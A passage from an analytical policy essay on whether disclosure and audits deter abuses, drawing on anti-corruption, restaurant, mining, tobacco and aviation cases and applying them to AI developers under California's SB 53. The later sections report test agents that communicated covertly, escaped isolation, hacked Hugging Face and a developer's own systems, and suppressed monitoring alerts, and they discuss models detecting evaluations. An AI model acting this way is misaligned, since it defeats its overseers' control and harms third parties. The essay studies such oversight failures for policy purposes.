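Kuecken and Valfort re-analysed the data in *Fighting corruption does improve schooling* and confirmed that the newspaper campaign had reduced diversion. They also found higher enrolment, but only when they measured it more accurately. They could not confirm that pupils learned more, and the journal version is titled *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*.

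Ugandan head teachers were in a similar position to the Javanese road workers. They were owed a definite sum, the newspaper helped them work out how much, and they knew which office to ask. However, Hubbard cites a World Bank evaluation of a related school grant, which found that disclosure worked only in communities "literate and assertive enough to act when abuse was revealed".

### Audits compared with public information

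The evidence from these studies is stronger for audits than for public information alone. Auditors can create a record where none existed and check whether it is true, and prosecutors can use the auditors' findings. A newspaper that prints a government's figures only brings them to more people. Auditors therefore strengthen the first two links in the chain, while publicity mainly strengthens the third.

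None of the studies supports keeping audits secret. Auditors in Java read their findings to the village, and the Brazilian audit office sent its findings to the media as well as to prosecutors. No experiment compared a published audit with one that only a regulator saw. The electoral penalty was larger in Brazilian towns with radio than in those without, which suggests that secrecy would have removed most of it, though legal penalties might have remained.

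On its own, public information reduces corruption most when it tells people what they personally are owed, and least when the loss is spread thinly over everyone, as when a village road is built with less gravel than was paid for. Most abuses of power by an AI company would be of the second kind, since few people would suffer enough individually to pursue a complaint.

### How far AI companies resemble mayors

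Frontier AI developers are easier to audit than Brazilian municipalities because there are far fewer of them. Brazil has about 5,500 municipalities, so it could audit only a small share at a time and had to rely on the fear of being picked in the lottery to deter corruption. A government could inspect every frontier developer each year, as the audit agency inspected every village chosen for audit in Olken's study.

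Inspectors of AI companies would find it harder to know what to look for than the engineers in Java, who could dig up a road and compare it with the bill. The main evidence of how a company has used its own model is in logs that the company stores and can edit or delete. There is also usually no benchmark, like the price of gravel, that would show how much is missing. And if inspectors examined only a company's tests for dangerous abilities, its leaders could move an abuse to some internal use that nobody examines, much as village officials may have turned to hiring relatives.

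Sanctions differ even more. A mayor who commits fraud can be prosecuted and voted out. A chief executive who misuses a model may not have broken any law that a prosecutor could easily apply, and citizens can't vote him out. They can elect politicians who promise to regulate him, but they are also voting on taxes and healthcare, and many of the people affected live in other countries and can't vote in those elections. Rival companies might publicise a competitor's failures as eagerly as the challenger in Vicosa did, though probably not failures they share.

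The Brazilian, Indonesian and Ugandan programmes also relied on a central government to expose officials below it, the kind of check that Bentham thought rulers might accept. A national government could do the same to an AI company that it wanted to restrain. But if the government itself wanted to use the company's models against its opponents, no higher authority would audit it, and these programmes offer little reason to think that exposure would stop it.

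## Evidence from companies in other industries

Companies often know much more about the dangers they create than the people who might punish them for it. A restaurant owner sees the kitchen every day, and a chemical plant's engineers know at least roughly what leaves the chimney. Several laws have made firms share such knowledge. Researchers have checked whether these laws led to safer food, cleaner air and fewer injuries, and found that the most famous success was weaker than it first looked.

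### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later, the county voted to give every restaurant a card showing the grade from its latest hygiene inspection, to be displayed in the window. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results.

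*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) followed 13,544 restaurants before and after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

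The hospital figure mattered most because generous grading could not cause a fall in illness. An inspector who knows that a grade will hang in the window may round it up. The Transparency Policy Project mentions some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, as well as research that found grade inflation in San Diego. Fung, Graham and Weil treated the cards as a model for disclosure policy, and nearly 30 jurisdictions from New York to South Korea later adopted restaurant grades.

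Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), who had believed the result, reanalysed it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. While planning a trial of grades around Seattle, they found that hospital admissions varied too much for them to detect even a 20% fall. To learn why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the original five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added reports of illness from doctors and laboratories. They found that a salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by eggs from a single ranch, had hit Southern California before the county introduced the cards and was already dying down when it did. Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, had much the same rise and fall in illness.

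| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (cards from January 1998) | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no cards) | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern California without Los Angeles, they found the same "effect", even though those counties had not introduced the cards. The effect in Los Angeles disappeared once they compared it with its southern neighbours and dropped the method's assumption that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed a common trend outside Los Angeles.

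In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but agree that the difference from the rest of Southern California is not significant. They suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. The outbreak is the simpler explanation, because Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found none, and San Diego is 120 miles from Los Angeles.

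Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still good evidence that diners and restaurants reacted to the cards. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study in San Francisco with the review site Yelp, similarly found that posting hygiene scores reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert. It is much less certain that any of this prevented illness.

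### Factories that report on themselves

Inspectors assign restaurant grades, but the US Toxics Release Inventory relies on factories to estimate their own releases of listed chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected these estimates since 1987 and publishes them. Reported releases fell by 43% between 1988 and 1999, and many people credited publicity for the decline.

Some of that fall may not have been real. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's own monitors and found that the readings did not always fall when companies reported large drops. They also found that the companies' figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit Benford's law, a pattern in many natural sets of figures where about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. This suggests inaccurate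 estimates but does not prove fraud, since careless rounding can also distort first digits. The problem may have eased, as Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found evidence that the lead figures became more accurate.

Factories that use less than a threshold amount of a chemical do not have to report it, so one that drops just below the threshold seems to have stopped polluting. Bennear (2008) estimated in *What do we really know?* that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in pollution in Massachusetts.

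Real improvements may also have had causes other than disclosure. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* examined oil refineries and found that they had become substantially cleaner, without switching to chemicals they didn't have to report. But most of the evidence pointed to ordinary regulation of other pollutants, which reduced toxic releases as a side effect. Investors showed no significant reaction when the figures on toxic releases came out. If disclosure helped, it was probably because state and local governments used the figures.

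A Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon, shows how badly such a system can fail. It reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016, and 5,556 pounds in each of the next three years. The EPA assumes that a fifth of such releases are hexavalent chromium, a potent carcinogen, and there were schools downwind. The news organisation ProPublica interviewed 39 people, including workers at the plant, and none had heard of the increase.

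The figures were wrong because Boeing had counted the chromium it bought and forgotten that most of it ended up on aeroplanes or in filters. For 2016, Boeing had told Oregon's regulator that it released 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium, while the EPA's assumption implied about 390 pounds. Oregon makes companies show their calculations and checks them, whereas the EPA had asked Boeing whether its data were accurate and accepted its assurance that they were.

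ProPublica then contacted the 200 facilities that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29% admitted errors. Companies that had overstated their pollution are probably overrepresented among the replies, because they had the most to gain from a correction. For four years, an official website carried figures suggesting that a famous company was poisoning a city, and nobody reacted, which is more worrying than the mistake itself.

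### Putting the record in front of people

Mine safety offers a cleaner test of whether it matters where information is published. Since 2000 a federal agency has posted the results of its mine inspections online, usually within a day. Few people looked at them, and those who did might not have learned which parent company was responsible, because the database often listed a mine under a subsidiary. Berkshire Hathaway, for example, owned several mines through two layers of energy companies.

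In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose safety information that was already online. They had to include serious safety violations in their financial reports and announce any "imminent danger order", a warning of immediate risk to miners, within four business days.

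*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to the 151 companies covered by the rule with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. After the change, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% at the covered companies' mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. The safety gains came with lower labour productivity at coal mines, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

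The two groups had followed similar trends for a decade and reacted in much the same way to a 2006 safety law that applied to every mine. This makes it less likely that large companies were merely responding to public anger after the explosion. Minor citations did not rise, which suggests that inspectors were not recording serious violations as minor ones to spare companies embarrassment.

When companies announced an imminent danger order, their share prices fell by an average of 0.41%. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investment. Christensen and colleagues add that top executives had to certify the reports every quarter, which made it harder for them to deny knowing about unsafe conditions.

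Water companies offer a related case because households usually can't choose another supplier. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) report an earlier estimate that total violations in Massachusetts fell by 30–44% after a 1996 law required suppliers to send customers information about violations of drinking-water standards. Their own results give stronger support for the basic duty to disclose than for the extra requirements to mail reports directly or post them online. Customers can still complain to officials, and managers may dislike having to tell them that their water didn't meet the standards.

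### What tobacco companies and Volkswagen hid

All these laws assume that a company will disclose roughly what it knows, even if it makes mistakes. Tobacco companies concealed what they knew for decades. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to cancer, they ran an advertisement in more than 400 American newspapers promising to support research into tobacco and health. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

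A month later newspapers began to publish Brown & Williamson papers that a paralegal had secretly copied. The state of Minnesota and a health insurer then sued the tobacco industry, and the court forced companies to hand over roughly 35 million pages. The 1998 settlement of that case opened these documents to the public. Later that year the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public.

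Outside scientists had already linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. The documents added proof that the companies had known of the danger while they spread doubt about it, which made the companies far easier to sue. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the industry drowned out independent research at moments when legislators might have acted, and that weak federal rules overrode tougher state ones. Independent evidence was available for decades, but no official was both able and willing to make full use of it.

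Volkswagen cheated on official emissions tests. Its diesel cars passed in the laboratory, where a car runs through a fixed routine on rollers. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so it was possible to meet the standard on the road.

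The group published the results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and still found excessive emissions. By September 2015, American regulators were refusing to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models. That month the company admitted that its software, installed in about 11 million cars worldwide, recognised the laboratory test and turned up the emissions controls during it. University engineers discovered the discrepancy, but it took a regulator with the power to block sales to make Volkswagen admit the cause.

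### Why pilots report in confidence

Publicity can also stop people from revealing what they know. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

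The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots, controllers and others have since filed well over a million reports.

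Suppose 500 crews a year misread the same chart. If one crew in a hundred admits it publicly, the regulator hears of five pilots, who may seem careless. If one in five reports it confidentially, the regulator hears of 100 and can see that the chart is at fault. The public can therefore learn more from confidential reporting, even though it never learns who made the mistakes. Security researchers use similar reasoning when they tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish it only after the company has had time to fix it.

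Nobody can say how many crashes the scheme has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons. The scheme also suits flying unusually well, because pilots rarely profit from their errors and would die in the same crash as their passengers. Volkswagen's engineers would not have reported their own software, even if promised confidentiality. The FAA's waiver excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents, and public investigators examine crashes. An AI company might use a confidential channel to report that a model had behaved dangerously in a test, but leaders who were misusing the model would not report themselves, and they might cite the channel as a reason to publish less.

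### Which conditions AI meets

Four conditions seem to help disclosure work: a simple measure, users who can go elsewhere, independent measurement and officials who can act.

| Case | Simple measure | Users could go elsewhere | Independent measurement | Officials could force change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Higher scores, doubtful effect on illness |
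| Toxic releases | No | Rarely | Rarely | Partly | Reported releases fell, real ones probably less |
| Mines | Yes | Investors could | Yes | Yes | Fewer citations and injuries |
| Tap water | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Fewer violations |
| Tobacco | No | Addiction made it hard | Yes | Not for decades | Long delay |
| Volkswagen | Yes | Yes | Only from 2013 | Yes | Confession and penalties |

Tap water improved even though customers could not switch suppliers. Tobacco companies avoided consequences for decades after outsiders had measured the danger. Measurement and official power seem to achieve more together than either does alone, and customer choice seems the easiest of the four conditions to do without. However, six well-known cases can't settle which condition matters most.

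AI has no measure as simple as the letter grade in a restaurant window. Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science for evaluating AI, so an overall safety grade would mostly reflect which tests someone had chosen to run. Even a simple total can mislead. In August 2025, the EPA announced *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives*. The same day, *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term* (Borst, 2025) pointed out that reported releases had risen by about 10% since 2021. They were also 21% lower than a decade earlier, so each headline had some basis. A count of specific events, such as how often a model evaded its safeguards, would be harder to spin than a grade if someone other than the developer decided what counted.

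Customers are a weak check here too, because someone who falls ill from an engineered virus may never have used the model that helped design it. Investors could partly fill the gap, and the loss they impose by selling grows with the company's value. If an AI developer worth $1 trillion lost 0.41% of its value, as the mining companies did on average, its owners would lose about $4 billion, far more than a $1 million fine. But mining investors had a financial reason to sell, because a danger order can close part of a mine. Refinery investors did not react significantly to toxic releases, and AI investors might likewise ignore a harm that falls on strangers.

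Outsiders could test Volkswagen's cars by renting a Jetta and driving it, but they have no such access to an AI model that a company uses only in-house. Models may also behave differently when tested. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect an evaluation, and unlike Volkswagen's software, a model might learn to do this without anyone intending it. Testers would therefore need to observe the model in ordinary use. Disclosing that the developer pays the testers would not make them impartial, and in some experiments disclosing a conflict of interest made advisers' advice more biased.

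Mine inspectors can order miners out of a dangerous area, and car regulators can refuse to certify a model. A government that could only publish an AI developer's test results would be closer to the position the EPA was in when it accepted Boeing's answer, with no practised way to check the results and little power to act on them.

Rare and delayed harms make all of this harder. If hospital admissions for food poisoning are too erratic to show whether restaurant hygiene cards work, counting AI catastrophes, which are much rarer, will not show whether a disclosure rule works. Smokers often fell ill decades after their first cigarette, when the companies had already made their money and many of the responsible executives had retired. Mining and aviation regulators count violations and near misses instead, which are common enough to study and happen before anyone dies. In AI, developers hold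 most records of near misses.

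## Disclosure rules for AI developers and their first year

Until January 2026, American AI developers mostly decided for themselves what to tell the public about the dangers of their models. Then a California law began requiring them to publish safety plans and report certain serious incidents. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and the law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone.

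### What developers publish by choice

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured developers' disclosures since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. The researchers list 100 pieces of information a developer could publish, such as how much computing power went into training or whether outsiders tested the model for dangers. They define a satisfactory answer for each item, and a company gets one point for each satisfactory answer it gives. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gives the results of all three editions.

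| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, public sources for the other six |

The drop in the average score from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the test. According to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they rewrote the indicators for the first time in 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these low scores, the average would have been about 49 and the drop about half as large. The rise in 2024 is also hard to interpret, because companies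 could submit previously unpublished information for the first time that year. On average, they revealed something new on about 17 of the 100 indicators.

Some of the decline was real. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The Israeli company AI21 Labs stopped publishing the computing power and energy it used in training. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025.

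The differences between companies are larger than the changes from year to year. IBM scored 95, and the top three, which all sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid ranking conspicuously low but gain little from ranking high. If so, publishing a ranking puts some pressure on the worst performers but almost none on the companies that build the most powerful models.

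A company earns a point for disclosing information, whatever the information shows, so a high score would not prove good conduct. Companies tend to publish tests of their models' abilities and dangers, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model has an ability or has merely seen the answers. Companies reveal least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

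Developers are also telling governments and each other things they don't tell the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) draws on more than 150 documents to assess 13 organisations. The partnership, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, found that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. The public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The leading organisations had made moderate progress on reporting incidents in a year, and the rest had made only limited progress.

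Private reports can still help a regulator who has the power to act on them. But voters don't see them, and in Brazil it was voters who punished corrupt mayors.

### What California's law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the bill's entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

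| Duty | Who has it | Who sees the result | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | The public | Review every year; publish and justify major changes within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must include risk assessments | The public | By the day of release |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
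| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law lets the developer choose its own rules on these matters, so the state can penalise it for breaking those rules but not for writing weak ones.

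A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, and a system card can serve as the report. If a company uses a model only internally, the state receives a summary of the risk assessments and the public receives nothing specific about that model. The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff who need to know. From January 2027, the office must publish anonymised information about safety incidents once a year, but it does not have to do the same for the internal-use summaries.

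The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

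This definition leaves out most insider misuse. Suppose again that the leaders of an AI company use an unreleased model to dig up private material on legislators. People direct the model throughout, it follows their instructions, and nobody is injured, so the scheme fits none of the three kinds. The company could send truthful summaries to the state every three months without ever mentioning the scheme. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, one of the few organisations that could use such a model to take power on a national scale.

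For the risks it covers, SB 53 strengthens several of the steps between an abuse and a sanction. It makes large developers write and publish plans that some might otherwise have kept private. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and it protects some employees who report dangers. But it does not let officials test a model, read a company's logs or delay a release. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which apply to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

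*Trust but Verify*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi, 2026), explains why legislators might accept a law as light as SB 53. AI changes so quickly that they risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Under it, companies are trusted to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies are supposed to verify the companies' claims.

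Trust is clearly better developed than verification in this arrangement. Ziosi accepts that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The study is more optimistic than the law's text seems to justify, because verification requires access, which SB 53 does not grant. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had also weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

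### New York, Illinois and the European Union

SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. New York's law, as Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days allowed under SB 53. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline would help officials respond while an incident is still unfolding, but how much it helps depends on which events the law defines as incidents.

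Confidential reports to one state may be of little use to the other 49. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York share its reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. More officials with the power to act would then see the information. It would stay hidden from rivals and criminals, but also from voters.

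The European Union's AI Act goes further than California's law. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and requires its developer to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their access to the market. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation.

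The power to restrict sales matters even more than the size of the fine. Volkswagen confessed to cheating on emissions tests when American regulators were refusing to approve its new diesel cars. The European Commission now has comparable leverage over AI companies that want European customers, but has had it for only a few months.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test used agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, and most of them ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to Narayan, the agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

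According to California's complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days (summarised in Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. They gained access to five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. On 21 July, OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

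Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, writes that the rules in force did not cover the break-in and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. California also said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The wording of SB 53 makes it easy to see why. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

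- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person is hurt or killed;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

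Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last kind could plausibly have applied. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but someone would have had to show that they did so by deceiving OpenAI and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely.

SB 53 therefore works like an aviation law that makes airlines report fatal crashes but not near misses. American pilots' confidential reports are so useful because they include near misses. The agents had escaped their developer's control and attacked a third party, which is close to the scenario legislators had in mind and differed mainly because of luck or restraint in the choice of target. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

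OpenAI deserves some credit for the announcement, but it is weak evidence that developers will disclose incidents when they don't have to, because Hugging Face had discovered the attack and could have published it at any time. OpenAI's handling of losses of control that no outsider had noticed is better evidence. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI later acknowledged more than 80 such incidents to state investigators and had disclosed only 27 of them to the public.

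Those figures come from one side in a lawsuit, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. Even so, only about a third of what the company knew seems to have reached the public. In the earlier invented example of a chain of disclosure, a true record had a 90% chance of reaching an outsider. Lowering that chance to a third would raise the sanction needed to deter a $100 million abuse from about $570 million to about $1.5 billion. The chance is probably even lower for deliberate abuses, since leaders have more reason to hide what they intended than what went wrong in a test.

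### What the disclosure caused

A great deal happened after 21 July, and only some of it depended on the public finding out.

In August, OpenAI announced that it was isolating its test environments more strictly, tightening access to the internet and adding monitoring. Axios reported at the time that the company paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for two weeks that month. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had again gained limited access to the internet. These pauses set the company back in a fast-moving industry. But it would have known about the failures even if nobody else had, and it had its own reasons to prevent another attack. Publicity may have made the pauses longer or more likely, but nothing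 in the public record shows that it caused them.

The disclosures by other companies are better evidence. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta revealed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. Presumably their engineers read the announcement, checked their own systems and found breakouts, or their executives decided the timing was good for releasing bad news. Either way, the public learned about an industry-wide problem that one company's private report to a regulator would probably not have revealed.

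OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. On 21 August it proposed extending the law to models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It was the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law. Public embarrassment probably influenced the request, and OpenAI may also have wanted a new duty to bind rivals that had not yet been caught.

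The details of the proposal favour the company. OpenAI wanted an incident to count if a model could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but not a failure that stays inside the developer. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that a swarm of OpenAI's experimental agents also attacked the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. Under OpenAI's definition, the state might never hear of such an attack, although it could be the first sign that a developer is losing control of its most powerful model.

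The disclosure probably mattered most to investigators. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the incident in September. *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (Cheng, 2026) reports that he described his office's scrutiny of the two companies in those words at the end of that month, following safety warnings from the companies themselves. The same day, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The figure of more than 80 incidents came from this investigation. So a disclosure that the law did not require led officials to use older powers, which brought out facts that the company had not published.

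Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than four months after the company's announcement. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, including detailed technical reports and independent reports.

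The suit relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance law, which cover a far wider range of conduct than SB 53. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If the court instead counted every customer OpenAI had misled, a million customers would bring that to $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take any profits from the alleged violations. An order to change how the company tests its models could restrain it more than any fine under SB 53. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

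Private groups have used the disclosures too. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed jointly with the consumer group Public Citizen and two others, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It cites the July attack and later reports that agents had accessed an Australian government health database and sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. It also quotes the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

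These suits could discourage other developers from studying and disclosing safety problems. Bonta's complaint quotes OpenAI's own reports that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that had never looked into these questions would have given him less to quote. But he also accuses OpenAI of hiding incidents, which gives developers a reason to publish more. Courts could encourage disclosure by treating developers more leniently if they report problems promptly and completely, much as aviation regulators do with pilots.

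The influence on other regulators is harder to trace. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, seeking documents about safety incidents, among other things. The FTC had begun its inquiry over the summer, so the July announcement may have prompted it. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December. The European inquiries very likely resulted from both companies' disclosures that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the EU's large fines may not apply to these incidents.

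### A watchdog compares two documents

In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four dangers: hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each danger it would assign the model to one of three risk tiers, each with particular safeguards.

The Midas Project, a small non-profit that monitors AI companies, then found no risk tiers in any of the reports that OpenAI published with its next three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's conclusion that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which does not include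 an assessment of loss of control, the danger that had just materialised at Hugging Face.

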